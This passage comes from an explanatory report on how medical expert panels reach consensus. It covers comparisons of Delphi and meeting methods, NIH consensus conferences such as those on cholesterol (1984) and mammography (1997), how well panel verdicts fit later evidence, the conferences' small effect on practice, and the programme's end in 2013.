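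But Graefe and Armstrong also chose questions on which no student was likely to have special knowledge. Members of a medical panel often have special knowledge and can learn from each other, so averaging their first answers would be a poorer substitute for discussion than it was in the experiment. Graefe and Armstrong expect the structured methods to benefit most when members have knowledge to share. That is plausible for the nominal group technique, in which everyone speaks, but less clear for a Delphi study that circulates only medians and not the members' reasons.

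Experts may also have more errors in common than the students did, which would leave less for averaging to remove.

The few comparisons with professionals do not show which method is best. In a study by Leape and colleagues, summarised by Murphy and colleagues, practising surgeons estimated the time and work that various medical services require, with one group of 19 using Delphi and one of 11 using a RAND-style meeting. The Delphi group's first private estimates differed from those of a national survey by 11.0 per cent, and the difference rose to 15.2 per cent after feedback. For the group that met, it rose from 12.6 to 21.0 per cent. If the survey was right, interaction made both groups less accurate, and talking did more harm than questionnaires. But the survey also consisted of individual judgements, which the groups may have improved on, and there was only one group per method.

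In *Human Computation as a New Method for Evidence-Based Knowledge Transfer*, Heselmans, Aertgeerts and colleagues (2013) came closer to the real task by having participants judge clinical options for which the strength of the evidence was known. The participants were 120 students in Leuven with nursing degrees and practical experience, and the subject was lower back pain. Eight groups used an online game that worked much like Delphi. The game paired each player with an anonymous partner, and if their answers differed, they saw the evidence and could change their minds. Seven other groups discussed the evidence in pairs, then met with a moderator. All participants gave their final answers in private.

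The researchers scored the answers by the quality of the evidence behind them. The online groups improved more than the meeting groups on all three topics for which there was evidence, by 0.56 standard deviations on medical imaging, 0.89 on drugs and 0.07 on choice of therapy. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the online method outperformed meetings where the evidence was controversial, a stronger conclusion than the results support. With 15 groups, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

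A hidden camera recorded the meetings, and the recordings may be the more useful result. Only 6 per cent of participants' arguments referred to the evidence, although everyone had received it and was taking a course in evidence-based health care. The groups therefore made little use of discussion for its intended purpose of weighing studies. Specialists may behave differently because they know the studies better, but they also have more experience of their own to talk about.

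In the laboratory, combining several private judgements beat relying on one person. This result is the most likely to carry over to real panels, because it rests on arithmetic and not on anything peculiar to students. The ranking of the methods is much less likely to carry over, because the differences were small and inconsistent even in the laboratory, and they depend on hierarchy, shared knowledge and group size, all of which differ on a real panel. The English trial is the best single guide for clinical guidelines, and it found no clear difference in agreement with research.

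### Has anyone tested the consensus conference against the alternatives?

Murphy and colleagues found no comparative study that included a consensus development conference, although the NIH had by then been running its programme for more than 20 years. The later trials by Hutchings and colleagues, Graefe and Armstrong, and Heselmans and colleagues did not include a conference either.

The ordinary meetings in the experiments are the closest comparison to an NIH panel, which also reached agreement by talking, without private ratings or a fixed rule for combining them. The comparison is still poor, because a typical experimental meeting had a handful of unprepared students, whereas an NIH panel had months to read, a day and a half of expert testimony and an audience that could object to its draft. Those features might outweigh the lack of structure in the panel's private session, or they might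 mainly have given the panellists more material with which to defend their first impressions.

Researchers have studied some parts of the conference separately. According to Murphy and colleagues, the University of Michigan evaluators of the NIH programme concluded that a chair who helps others to contribute is one of the most important factors in a successful conference. This evidence is only observational, because nobody randomly assigned good and bad chairs to panels. Experiments on facilitators elsewhere have had mixed results. One found that a facilitator led to better decisions, while another found a benefit only for the group's cohesion and the way it worked.

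Two laboratory findings count against the NIH format. Groups under severe time pressure concentrated on finishing, and their initial preferences had more influence on the outcome, while groups under moderate pressure paid closer attention to the information. A panel that had to produce a statement overnight was probably under severe pressure. Groups that had to be unanimous were also more likely to stick to their first decision than groups that decided by majority. Neither experiment involved medical experts, so the findings give reason to suspect a weakness in the format but don't show how much it mattered.

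A direct test would have been expensive but not difficult to design. The organisers could have given several panels the same systematic review, randomly assigned half to a conference and half to private ratings with a meeting, and repeated this for several questions on which results from large trials were due. Each method would have needed more than one panel, because panels using the same method can differ as much as the hysterectomy panels did. The NIH convened only one panel for each conference, so its programme never produced this comparison.

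## Did panel verdicts follow the evidence, and did they hold up?

Researchers can check a panel's verdict against the studies that existed when it met or against later ones. The results can differ, because a better trial may later disprove a verdict based on a correct reading of the evidence, or confirm one that went beyond the evidence.

In 1985, an NIH conference panel endorsed chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery. Baratz reports that Levitt and colleagues re-examined five of the papers behind the endorsement and found problems in how the trials were run or analysed. They also warned that an ordinary literature search misses many negative and inconclusive trials because they are never published. But they did not check all of the panel's sources, and when other researchers later pooled the results of many trials, they found that chemotherapy did reduce deaths from breast cancer.

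### How often did English groups agree with the research?

The most direct test against existing research used 16 of the English groups described earlier, those in which clinicians met in person to rate treatments for chronic fatigue, irritable bowel and back pain. Researchers compared the ratings with the findings of studies of those treatments.

The experiment had a factorial design, meaning that it tested every combination of three factors: the mix of professions in a group, the assumed level of resources, and whether the group received a literature review. There were eight combinations with two groups each, so all 16 groups contribute to each comparison.

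The groups agreed with the research in 51 per cent of 192 scenarios. Guessing between "for" and "against" would succeed about as often, while guessing among three possible verdicts would succeed only a third of the time. The researchers had chosen a hard test. Carpenter and colleagues explain that British doctors commonly treated these three conditions in ways that conflicted with the research. For example, they prescribed antidepressants for chronic fatigue despite a lack of evidence that the drugs worked. Groups would probably agree with the research more often on a subject where ordinary practice already followed it.

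Groups were more likely to agree with the research if they received the literature review or were made up only of GPs. The assumption about resources made no difference. Agreement was also more likely when the evidence matched what clinicians already believed. Recordings of four of the meetings showed that members' clinical experience and opinions of research affected how they used the studies.

The advantage of GP-only groups weakens the argument that mixed panels judge better. Perhaps the mental health professionals, who had stronger preferences among the treatments, gave less weight to the review. But the experiment compared only one mixture of two professions, so it provides little evidence about a panel that adds a statistician or a patient.

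Departing from the research can be justified. A GP, for example, may have good reason to think that her patients are unlike those in the trials. The researchers accepted that judgement is unavoidable, but wanted groups to explain any departure from the literature so that readers can tell whether it was carefully considered or just habit.

A companion analysis, *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005), measured how far members of the same 16 groups disagreed by averaging each rating's distance from the group's median. If five people rate a scenario 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8, the median is 7 and the average distance is 0.8. Members agreed more closely on the two behavioural therapies than on antidepressants or brief psychodynamic therapy, and more closely about patients who were depressed or willing to try any treatment.

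None of the three design features had a significant effect on disagreement, although a study of 16 groups could easily miss a modest effect. Hutchings and colleagues concluded that the method was robust, because the level of disagreement did not depend on how the organisers ran it. The two analyses together are less reassuring, because the literature review brought the verdicts closer to the research without detectably reducing disagreement among members. So readers can't tell from a panel's level of agreement alone whether it had seen the evidence.

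### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

A panel can also recommend the right treatment with more confidence than the studies justify. Many guideline panels now grade both the quality of the evidence and the strength of each recommendation. A strong recommendation implies that almost all well-informed patients would make the same choice, so a busy doctor may spend little time discussing the alternatives.

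Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, examined 2,528 recommendations from the joint guidelines of the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association and from the guidelines of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Both sets of guidelines label recommendations as either evidence based or consensus based, and generally use "consensus based" when the evidence is insufficient. To compare the two kinds fairly, Yao and colleagues looked at those that rested on low-quality evidence and counted how many of each were nevertheless strong.

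Strong advice on weak evidence is sometimes reasonable, and an international working group on grading accepts it in five situations. For instance, a panel may strongly recommend a drug that might save patients who would otherwise probably die, or strongly advise against one that might do catastrophic harm. The last column leaves out recommendations that fit one of these situations.

| Guidelines and label | Recommendations on low-quality evidence | Strong | Strong without an accepted justification |
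|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, consensus based | 200 | 115 (58%) | 111 (56%) |
| Heart disease, evidence based | 304 | 117 (38%) | 95 (31%) |
| Cancer, consensus based | 292 | 92 (32%) | 72 (25%) |
| Cancer, evidence based | 112 | 30 (27%) | 10 (9%) |

In the heart guidelines, 98 per cent of the strong consensus-based recommendations on weak evidence favoured an intervention, compared with 81 per cent of the evidence-based ones. In the cancer guidelines, the figures were 83 and 60 per cent.

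The heart disease result is fairly solid. The odds of an unjustified strong recommendation were 2.6 times as high under the consensus label (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 3.7). The cancer result is less certain. The odds ratio for all strong recommendations was 2.9 (1.1 to 7.8) in a statistical model that allows for similarity between recommendations in the same guideline, but only about 1.3 when calculated from the counts in the table. For unjustified recommendations, the model gives an odds ratio of 5.1, with a wide interval of 1.6 to 16.0 because the evidence-based group contained only ten of them.

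Some of the recommendations classed as "unjustified" are sensible advice. One example in the study is a strong recommendation that doctors calculate a patient's individual risks before a heart valve procedure and discuss them with the patient. The evidence is weak mainly because hardly anyone would run a trial in which doctors skipped this step. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out such statements of good practice. If panels use the consensus label for them more often, overconfidence does not explain all of the difference in the table.

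The study suggests that calling a recommendation "consensus based" lets a panel be less careful about matching its advice to its evidence. It doesn't compare panels with another way of judging evidence, since panels wrote both kinds of recommendation.

The label "evidence-based" offers limited protection against strong recommendations based on weak evidence. Yao and colleagues cite earlier studies of three organisations that issue only evidence-based recommendations. When the evidence was weak, the World Health Organization made strong recommendations 53 per cent of the time and the Endocrine Society 47 per cent, while UpToDate, an electronic reference work for doctors, did so only 8 per cent of the time. These rates vary more than the rates for evidence-based and consensus-based recommendations differ, so an organisation's habits may matter more than what it calls its method.

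The subject matters too. In *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (2023), Chong, Sharp and colleagues analysed eight Irish national guidelines, half of them about emergencies. Of 135 recommendations with weak evidence or no studies behind them, 96 (71 per cent) were strong. Chong and colleagues matched about seven in ten of the strong recommendations that had some evidence to one of the five accepted situations, most often a threat to life, though none of the guidelines had given this as its reason. Most of the others dealt with local procedure, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task.

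### The 1984 cholesterol conference

In December 1984 an NIH panel advised nearly all Americans to change their diets to prevent heart disease. The main reason for the conference was a large drug trial whose results had appeared that January.

*The Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial results* (1984) reports a trial of 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol but no symptoms of heart disease. Researchers gave half the men the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine and the other half a placebo, for an average of 7.4 years. Over seven years, 7 per cent of the drug group and 8.6 per cent of the placebo group had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. At that rate, doctors would have to treat about 63 such men for seven years to prevent one of them from having a heart attack or dying of coronary disease.

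Coronary deaths were 24 per cent lower in the drug group. Deaths from all causes were only 7 per cent lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. This reduction was smaller partly because more men in the drug group died from violence or accidents. According to Baratz, the investigators could think of no plausible way for the drug to cause such deaths and attributed the excess to chance.

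The trial could not show the effect of changing diet, because the men in both groups followed the same moderate cholesterol-lowering diet. It also included no women, no children and nobody with ordinary cholesterol levels. Yet Time's *Hold the Eggs and Butter* told readers that anyone who took the results seriously might never look at an egg or a steak the same way again.

The panel recommended a diet lower in total fat, saturated fat and cholesterol for everyone aged two or older. It relied heavily on studies comparing countries and on studies of migrants. If people from a country with little heart disease move to one with a fattier diet and start having more heart attacks, their genes can't explain the increase. But migrants may also change how much they smoke, exercise and earn, so these studies are weaker evidence about diet than a trial would be.

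Edward Ahrens, a cholesterol researcher at Rockefeller University, accused the panel of "unjustifiable extrapolations" from the clinical trials. He doubted that anyone had shown the diet to be effective or safe for everyone over the age of two. He also complained that the statement gave too little detail for people who wanted to follow it. The science journalist Gina Kolata also questioned using a small benefit in high-risk men to support advice for everybody else.

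Michael Oliver, a cardiologist in Edinburgh, blamed the procedure. He thought the panel had too little time and was biased against cholesterol from the start, and that the format forced a consensus where there wasn't one. He suggested that a small group of experts spend two years reviewing the literature, or at least that experts meet for a full week.

In two letters titled *Consensus conference on cholesterol and heart disease*, Jacoby, Rose and Steinberg (1985) rejected the charge that the result was preordained. They argued that the process involved a scientific review and did not inhibit disagreement, and they cited research linking blood cholesterol to heart disease. That research was a good defence of the panel's claim about causes, but it did not settle whether a healthy two-year-old should change diet.

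Daniel Steinberg, who had chaired the conference, made a better argument for the broad advice a few years later. He argued that, with 500,000 fatal heart attacks a year, even a small percentage reduction would save many people (Los Angeles Times, 1989). A 5 per cent reduction, for example, would prevent 25,000 deaths. By the same arithmetic, a diet that killed one person in 10,000 each year would cause about 23,000 deaths in a population of 230 million. Nobody had shown that the diet did this, but a panel that advises a whole population needs strong evidence of safety as well as of benefit. Ahrens and Steinberg disagreed mainly about which side had to produce its evidence first.

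Steinberg also said that more than 98 per cent of experts thought the treatment guidelines of the time were right, but there was less agreement on the details. O'Brien (1991), in *Cholesterol and Coronary Heart Disease*, a review from a British institute founded by the drug industry, notes that American and European consensus statements gave different cholesterol levels at which doctors should start treatment. The choice affected millions of people, since treating everyone above 6.5 millimoles per litre would have meant advising about a quarter of the population to follow a special diet.

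Later trials strongly supported the panel on the benefits of lowering high cholesterol. These trials tested statins, which lower it much more than cholestyramine does. In 1994 a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 heart patients found that a statin cut total deaths by 30 per cent and did not increase deaths from causes other than heart disease. A year later, a trial of 6,595 Scottish men with high cholesterol and no previous heart attack found that a statin reduced coronary events by 31 per cent. *Two New Cholesterol Trials* describes a third trial, of 9,014 people in Australia and New Zealand who had already had a heart attack or unstable angina. Its organisers stopped it in 1997 because the statin was reducing major coronary events. Steinberg calls the arrival of statins "the end of the controversy" in the title of *An interpretive history of the cholesterol controversy, part V* (2006).

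Statin trials settled only part of the dispute, because a drug trial is a poor test of diet, whether the drug is a statin or cholestyramine. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, assigned nearly 49,000 older women to a low-fat diet or their usual one and found no significant difference in heart disease after eight years. However, the diet cut all kinds of fat and barely lowered the women's cholesterol. In 2020 Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, pooled trials of cutting saturated fat and found about 17 per cent fewer cardiovascular events, but little or no effect on deaths. So the panel's advice on saturated fat has held up moderately well, and better than its advice to eat less fat of every kind.

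A Finnish trial that began around 1990 enrolled about 1,000 infants. Children whose families were advised to cut saturated fat had lower cholesterol and grew normally, which resolves much of Ahrens's worry about safety. The participants are now in their thirties, too young to show whether starting so early prevents heart attacks.

The panel was right that high cholesterol causes heart disease, but its advice was broader than the evidence of 1984 supported, as Ahrens argued. Calling the whole statement "right" or "wrong" would leave out most of this.

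### Mammography for women in their forties

In January 1997 another NIH panel, on breast cancer screening for women aged 40 to 49, was criticized for recommending too little. Trials had shown fairly clearly that mammography reduced breast cancer deaths among women over 50. In younger women the benefit seemed smaller and took longer to appear, and in 1993 NIH's National Cancer Institute had stopped recommending routine screening for them.

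The panel concluded that the data did not justify recommending mammograms to all women in their forties, and that each woman should decide for herself. The institute's director, Richard Klausner, publicly disagreed. In early February the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution in favour of screening these women. In late March the institute, on the advice of its advisory board, recommended a mammogram every one to two years from the age of 40, although no new trial had settled the question in the two months since the panel's verdict.

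A British trial of about 161,000 women later gave a better estimate of the benefit. Over the first ten years, 1.5 of every 1,000 women offered yearly mammograms from about the age of 40 died of breast cancer, compared with 2.0 of every 1,000 who were not. That is a quarter fewer deaths, or one death prevented for every 2,000 women offered screening. Many more women had false alarms, which can lead to further scans and biopsies.

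The panel and its critics could both accept these figures. A woman who fears cancer more than a needless biopsy will want the mammogram, and another may reasonably decline. The panel's advice allowed for that difference but left women to weigh complicated evidence by themselves. The critics thought even a small chance of saving a life justified a clear recommendation.

Official advice has moved in both directions since. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that reviews preventive care, advised that women in their forties should decide individually whether to have mammograms. In 2024 it recommended one every two years from 40 to 74, relying largely on computer models and on rising rates of breast cancer among younger women. Britain's national programme still starts at about 50. The trial data show a real but small benefit, which isn't enough to establish which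 of these policies is correct.

### Did later trials confirm the ratings?

Ratings are easier to test than statements because each applies to a specific type of patient, whom a later trial may include. One such test involved carotid endarterectomy, in which surgeons clear a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent a stroke. A RAND panel rated its uses in the 1980s, before the main trials. In one of those trials, reported in 1991, surgery cut the risk of a stroke on the affected side within two years from 26 to 9 per cent among patients with recent symptoms and a severely narrowed artery.

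In 1998 Paul Shekelle, Mark Chassin and Rolla Edward Park compared the panel's ratings with the results of the trials. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios. This is encouraging, because the panellists could not have known the results, but those scenarios covered just under 30 per cent of the operations that surgeons had performed in 1981. Trials also tend to recruit patients who clearly have the condition and have few other illnesses, so the ratings that trials can check may be the ones that were easiest to get right.

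Researchers can also test a panel's criteria by following patients for whom the criteria favoured an operation, and comparing those who had it with those who didn't. Harry Hemingway and colleagues did this in London with 2,552 patients whose heart arteries had been X-rayed. A panel of nine had rated when bypass surgery and balloon treatment were appropriate. By its ratings, bypass surgery was appropriate for 1,353 of the patients, 26 per cent of whom received only drugs. The patients who received only drugs were about four times as likely to die or have a heart attack over about two and a half years as those who had the operation.

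Such a large difference suggests that the panel had identified people who needed surgery. But the study was observational, and surgeons may have turned down the frailest patients. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but they could not adjust for everything a surgeon notices.

As with reliability, the results for rating panels don't carry over to the NIH's less precise statements.

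### Why well-known failures don't give an error rate

Critics of the NIH programme repeatedly cite the same few conferences, such as those on cholesterol and liver transplantation. These cases help explain how a panel can go wrong, but they can't show how often this happened.

A list of panel statements that later research contradicted doesn't give an error rate unless we also know how many statements were tested. Suppose a critic can name eight such statements among the NIH's roughly 160. The error rate would be 5 per cent if later research had tested all 160, but 40 per cent if it had tested only 20. A list of successes has the same limitation.

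The statements that get tested are also unrepresentative. Researchers are more likely to run a large trial when they doubt the accepted answer, so tested verdicts may be wrong more often than the rest. Vague statements can make panels look more accurate, because no trial can contradict advice to operate on "selected patients". A panel that concluded the evidence was inadequate wasn't wrong if a later trial finds that the treatment works.

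Even a complete count of the verdicts that held up would need a baseline. If 85 of every 100 treatments that reached a conference worked, a panel that endorsed everything would be right 85 per cent of the time without reading any studies. A panel shows skill only if it does better than that, which requires correctly rejecting some of the treatments that don't work.

A fair follow-up would start from the full list of statements and divide each one into separate claims, as the cholesterol case requires. Reviewers would then do a systematic review of the later evidence on each claim. Ideally, the people judging that evidence would not know what the panel had said.

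The NIH's repeat conferences allow a smaller version of this test. The NIH lists conferences on chemotherapy or other additional treatment for breast cancer in 1980, 1985 and 2000, hip replacement in 1982 and 1994, cochlear implants in 1988 and 1995, and hepatitis C in 1997 and 2002. Comparing the conferences on each subject would show how often a later panel changed the advice. The comparison would probably overstate how often the first panel had been wrong, because the NIH had more reason to return to a subject when the evidence or technology had changed. For example, a 1994 panel might recommend an artificial hip that did not exist in 1982.

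## Did the conferences change medical practice, and why did the NIH end them?

A correct verdict helps patients only if doctors act on it. According to NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*, the conferences were for subjects on which practice lagged behind strong evidence, so a change in practice is a fair test of the programme.

In the 1980s the NIH commissioned the RAND Corporation to test whether the conferences changed medical practice. The main report, *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989), covers what doctors knew and thought about the conferences and how they treated patients. To study treatment, RAND's researchers used the medical records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals across Washington State to compare their care with 12 recommendations from four panels, on breast cancer surgery, steroid receptors in breast cancer,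 caesarean birth and coronary bypass surgery. The records covered the 24 months before each conference and months 13 to 24 after it, so doctors had a year to hear the advice and adjust.

The conferences mostly failed to change what doctors did, although the NIH had moderate success in reaching the doctors it targeted. Brook had helped develop RAND's rating method, a rival to the conference, but any preference he had for it could have had little effect on the result, which came from counting operations and tests in hospital records.

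### How did RAND separate a conference's effect from a trend?

Medical practice changes all the time, so a recommended test may become more common after a conference for unrelated reasons. The researchers also couldn't compare hospitals that the conferences had reached with hospitals they hadn't, because the NIH published its statements nationally. Instead, they divided the period before each conference into two years and used the difference between them to estimate the existing trend. If care changed faster than that trend after the conference, the conference probably had an effect.

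Sox's *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns* gives the results for four of the recommendations. The last column below continues the change between the first two years shown in a straight line for two more years, roughly the time from the middle of the second year shown to the middle of the third.

| Recommendation | Two years before | Year before | After the conference | If the trend had continued |
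|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the breast and the lymph nodes in the armpit for early breast cancer | 74% | 79% | 84% | 89% |
| Test every breast tumour for oestrogen receptors | 54% | 78% | 86% | 100% |
| Let low-risk women with a previous caesarean try a vaginal birth | 6% | 11% | 29% | 21% |
| X-ray the heart's arteries at a patient's first admission for unstable angina | 14% | 29% | 24% | 59% |

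Only attempted vaginal births rose faster than the trend, but Sox reports that the conference had no measurable effect on them. A straight-line trend is a crude guide, especially when a percentage starts very low or is already near 100.

Sox thinks the conference increased receptor testing, because testing was significantly more common afterwards than in the whole period before. But a steady rise that began before the conference would give the same result. The share of patients who went without the test halved in the year between the first two measurements, from 46 to 22 per cent, and then fell by only about a third over the next two years. This looks more like the usual spread of a new test than a response to the panel.

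Overall compliance with the recommendations rose throughout the study, but more slowly after the conferences than before. It was still below 50 per cent for 6 of the 11 criteria that Sox counts, so in many cases doctors had plenty of room to change.

In *Changing Practice Patterns in the Management of Primary Breast Cancer* (1990), three of the RAND researchers, Kosecoff, Kanouse and Brook, looked more closely at the 573 breast cancer patients. The conference had recommended that surgeons first take a biopsy and then discuss the options with the patient before any larger operation. Surgeons did not use this two-step procedure more often after the conference, and their use of the recommended mastectomy did not change either. Only 4 per cent of patients' records explicitly gave the stage of the cancer before surgery, and 29 per cent gave it afterwards. The panel's advice on mastectomy was for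 stages 1 and 2, so it was hard to tell from most records whether the advice applied.

Doctors who knew about the breast cancer conference followed its recommendations more closely than those who didn't, but Kaluzny reports in *Dissemination and Impact of Consensus Development Statements* that this difference existed before the conference. A survey taken only afterwards would have made the conference look successful. Doctors who keep up with research are more likely both to hear about a conference and to be practising in line with it already.

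The study could have missed a small effect. If the 573 patients were spread evenly over the three years, there were about 190 a year, and chance alone could move a compliance rate of around 80 per cent by about 8 points. Kaluzny also warns against generalising from a single region. The records end two years after each conference, too early to show effects through textbooks, the training of new doctors or the guidelines of professional societies. The evaluation is good evidence that these four conferences did not produce large, quick changes in Washington hospitals.

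### Did other studies find a change?

In *The Consensus Development Program* (1992), Sherman, Potosky and colleagues used the National Cancer Institute's tumour registries to study the June 1987 conference on prostate cancer. The share of eligible patients who received the recommended treatments did not rise any faster after the conference than before it. Most of these researchers worked for the NIH, including Ferguson, the programme's director, so they had little reason to understate an effect. The registries cover whole regions, so the study is a useful check on the results from ten hospitals.

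Breast conservation, in which surgeons remove the tumour but leave most of the breast, looks more like a success. In June 1990 an NIH panel concluded that it was preferable to mastectomy for most women with early cancer, because they survived equally long and kept the breast. *Breast conservation, mastectomy and axillary surgery in New South Wales women* reports that people widely credit the trials of the 1980s, and the consensus statements that followed, with the spread of the operation in Europe and the United States. The spread began in the mid-to-late 1980s, so the 1990 panel can't have started it, but may have helped to sustain it. Nobody can separate the panel's influence from that of the trials it relied on.

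The clearest change came in Norway, after a conference on ultrasound in pregnancy held before the 1995 one that supports the country's present policy. Researchers found from a national register of ultrasound procedures that the average number of scans per woman fell afterwards. Kaluzny doubts that the conference statement alone caused the fall, because the national Health Directorate had adopted it as the official guideline. That made the panel's advice government policy, which the NIH had been careful to avoid with its own panels.

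In Sweden, researchers surveyed doctors instead of checking records. In the groups of doctors that one conference was meant for, 86 to 94 per cent had heard of it, but only about 7 to 10 per cent said its statement had led them to change anything. In a sample of Swedish politicians and health administrators, 83 per cent could identify the outcome of at least one conference. By comparison, only 41 per cent of American doctors in a national survey had heard of the NIH programme.

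A study from Ontario suggests that even the modest Swedish figure for changes in practice may be too high. For *Do practice guidelines guide practice?* (1989), Lomas and colleagues surveyed hospitals and obstetricians before and after the release of a Canadian consensus statement recommending fewer caesareans. The statement was nationally endorsed and widely distributed. Afterwards, 87 to 94 per cent of the obstetricians knew about it, and more than four in five agreed with it. A third said they had changed their practice because of it. The obstetricians also reported that repeat caesareans had fallen from 72.2 to 61.1 per cent of women who had already had one.

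Hospital discharge data did not support this. Actual caesarean rates were 15 to 49 per cent higher than the obstetricians reported, so a reported rate of 20 per 100 births would mean an actual rate of between 23 and 30. The rate had been rising before the statement, and this trend changed only slightly afterwards. The obstetricians may have underreported their rates without meaning to, since they had favoured fewer caesareans even before the statement, and people may more easily remember cases that fit their intentions.

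The NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *History of ODP* goes further, crediting the conferences with a major influence on breast cancer screening, knee replacement and the use of steroids before premature births. It cites no measurements, but RAND and Sherman's team did not study these subjects, so their results don't refute it. Researchers have done careful before-and-after studies of only a handful of the roughly 160 statements, so some of the others may well have had an effect.

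### Why did so little change?

The same was true of clinical trials. Sox describes a review by Harvey Fineberg of 28 studies of whether trials had influenced doctors. Fineberg's criteria were a record of what doctors did beforehand, evidence that they knew the result, a clear implication for practice, and a change that came after publication. Only ten of the studies were suitable for analysis. Practice had changed markedly in four, but in two of those the change began before the trial, which left only two strong cases of a published result changing what doctors did.

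Doctors do change their practice, however. Sox points out that they had given up radical mastectomy and were sending patients home a week after an uncomplicated heart attack, compared with three weeks 20 years earlier. Such changes fit the research, but they usually build up from many sources over years, so the effect of any one trial or conference is hard to isolate.

One explanation is that the NIH chose subjects on which practice was already changing. Solomon's argument that conferences came after researchers had settled the question supports this. The explanation fits receptor testing well, since more than three quarters of patients were having the test before any panel could have influenced their doctors. In 1990 the Institute of Medicine recommended that organisers analyse current practice before choosing a subject, drafting the questions and writing the statement. That would have helped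 them avoid telling doctors to do what most of them already did. But the explanation does not account for the criteria that doctors still met less than half the time.

Another suspect is the wording of the statements. Kahan, Kanouse and Winkler (1984), in *Variations in the Content and Style of NIH Consensus Statements, 1979-1983*, analysed 24 statements for features that might affect whether doctors noticed and followed them. They found three characteristics, each suggesting a different style:

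- **Discursive** statements are long and abstract and contain few recommendations.
- **Didactic** statements give practical and detailed guidance.
- **Scholarly** statements set out the current scientific evidence in more detail than most.

A surgeon deciding what to do next week would get more help from a didactic statement than from a discursive one. Kahan and colleagues thought a statement's style might affect its acceptance, but Kaluzny knew of no systematic study of whether style influenced doctors' decisions.

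Many doctors wanted firmer advice. In November 1992 the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services surveyed the heads of family medicine, neurology and oncology at every American medical school. Of those who knew the programme, only 38 per cent strongly agreed that its recommendations were directive enough, and 40 per cent that they were practical. Among family doctors, both figures were 26 per cent. Some respondents called the statements bland, and some family doctors complained that panels of research specialists wrote for patients unlike theirs. The NIH was partly responsible, because it discouraged firm instructions to avoid looking like a regulator.

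However, vague wording can't explain RAND's result. The researchers could compare records only with recommendations precise enough to check, such as "test every breast tumour for oestrogen receptors", and these were, if anything, the most likely to have an effect.

The NIH also had trouble reaching general doctors. In RAND's national survey, cancer specialists knew the programme best and family doctors least. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* printed most of the statements, but its readers were no more likely than other doctors to know about the programme once the researchers adjusted for specialty and type of practice. Reading specialist journals and belonging to a well-defined network of colleagues were better predictors of awareness. The NIH could probably have reached more doctors by posting statements to them. In an experiment around St Louis, doctors in five specialties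 who received a statement directly were significantly more likely to know about the conference and its recommendations than doctors who didn't.

RAND suggested using continuing education, the courses and hospital sessions that keep doctors up to date, because specialists and teachers often pass new findings on to other doctors. The Inspector General's survey tested this idea. Of the department heads, 52 per cent had sponsored a session that covered a recent NIH conference, ranging from 77 per cent in oncology to 30 per cent in family medicine. More than a quarter of the heads of family medicine had never heard of the programme. Among those who had run a session on surgery for severe obesity, only 44 per cent knew that the NIH had issued a statement on it. One respondent asked how a practising doctor could know all the conferences.

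The evidence from Ontario suggests that fixing these weaknesses would not have been enough. Nearly every obstetrician there knew about the statement and most agreed with it, but the caesarean rate hardly changed. They knew the statement less well than they thought, though, and answered only 67 per cent of questions about its content correctly.

Lomas and colleagues concluded that guidelines may make doctors willing to change, but are unlikely to change practice quickly unless something also rewards the change or removes a penalty for it. They wanted most incentives to be local, possibly supported by changes in how the whole health system pays for care. An NIH panel could not offer such rewards, and its statement had to compete with drug and equipment salesmen and with the habits of doctors' own hospitals. The drop in scans in Norway, where a government body backed the panel, fits this explanation.

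However, the case for incentives rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. The Norwegian study had no comparison group, and neither study compared a statement with incentives to the same statement without them. Still, of these explanations, only incentives fit the Ontario case, where doctors had heard the advice and approved of it.

### The end of the programme

The programme was slowing down before the NIH closed it. NIH's *Previous Conference Statements* lists at least three conferences in 2010, counting state-of-the-science conferences, but only one in 2011 and none in 2012. One of the 2010 panels considered vaginal birth after a caesarean, which RAND had found to be rare in Washington's hospitals three decades earlier.

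On 10 January 2012 the NIH merged OMAR, which ran the conferences, into its parent, the Office of Disease Prevention (ODP). *About the ODP Reorganization* gives the reasons as better coordination of prevention research and more efficient use of staff and money. The NIH planned to hold fewer consensus conferences, limited to the most important subjects, and it dropped the state-of-the-science conferences. The last consensus conference, on diagnosing diabetes in pregnancy, was scheduled for October 2012 but took place on 4–6 March 2013. The NIH formally retired the programme that year.

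The NIH Office of Disease Prevention explains that few organisations reviewed medical evidence when the programme began, but many now do, including the US Preventive Services Task Force, the National Academies and Cochrane. It calls them "other able parties". *Developing a Strategic Plan for the NIH Office of Disease Prevention* (Murray, 2014), by the office's director, adds the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which already commissioned the NIH panels' systematic reviews.

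This is a good reason to stop paying for another review of the same studies, but a weaker reason to stop having a panel make recommendations. Cochrane assesses evidence and leaves recommendations to others, while the Preventive Services Task Force deals only with prevention. Neither would decide which patients should have a new operation. Much of that work has gone to the medical societies, whose guidelines doctors and insurers use every day. Their panels often include specialists who perform the procedure, a problem the NIH's neutral panels were meant to solve.

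In explaining its decision, the NIH also did not say whether the conferences had worked. By 2013 its own staff and contractors had been reporting for a quarter of a century that they could find little effect on practice. These findings may have made the programme easier to end, but they can hardly have been the immediate cause, because the NIH continued it for more than 20 years after RAND's report.

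In *Between Bench and Bedside*, the historian Todd Olszewski places the programme within a longer uncertainty about the NIH's purpose. The agency's main job was to produce new knowledge, and its leaders never settled how far they were also responsible for what doctors did with it. This uncertainty does not by itself explain why the NIH ended the conferences, but it makes the decision easier to understand. The NIH had run them with some discomfort from the start, and once other organisations were offering similar advice, it could return to research without leaving an obvious gap.

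### From advice for doctors to gaps in research

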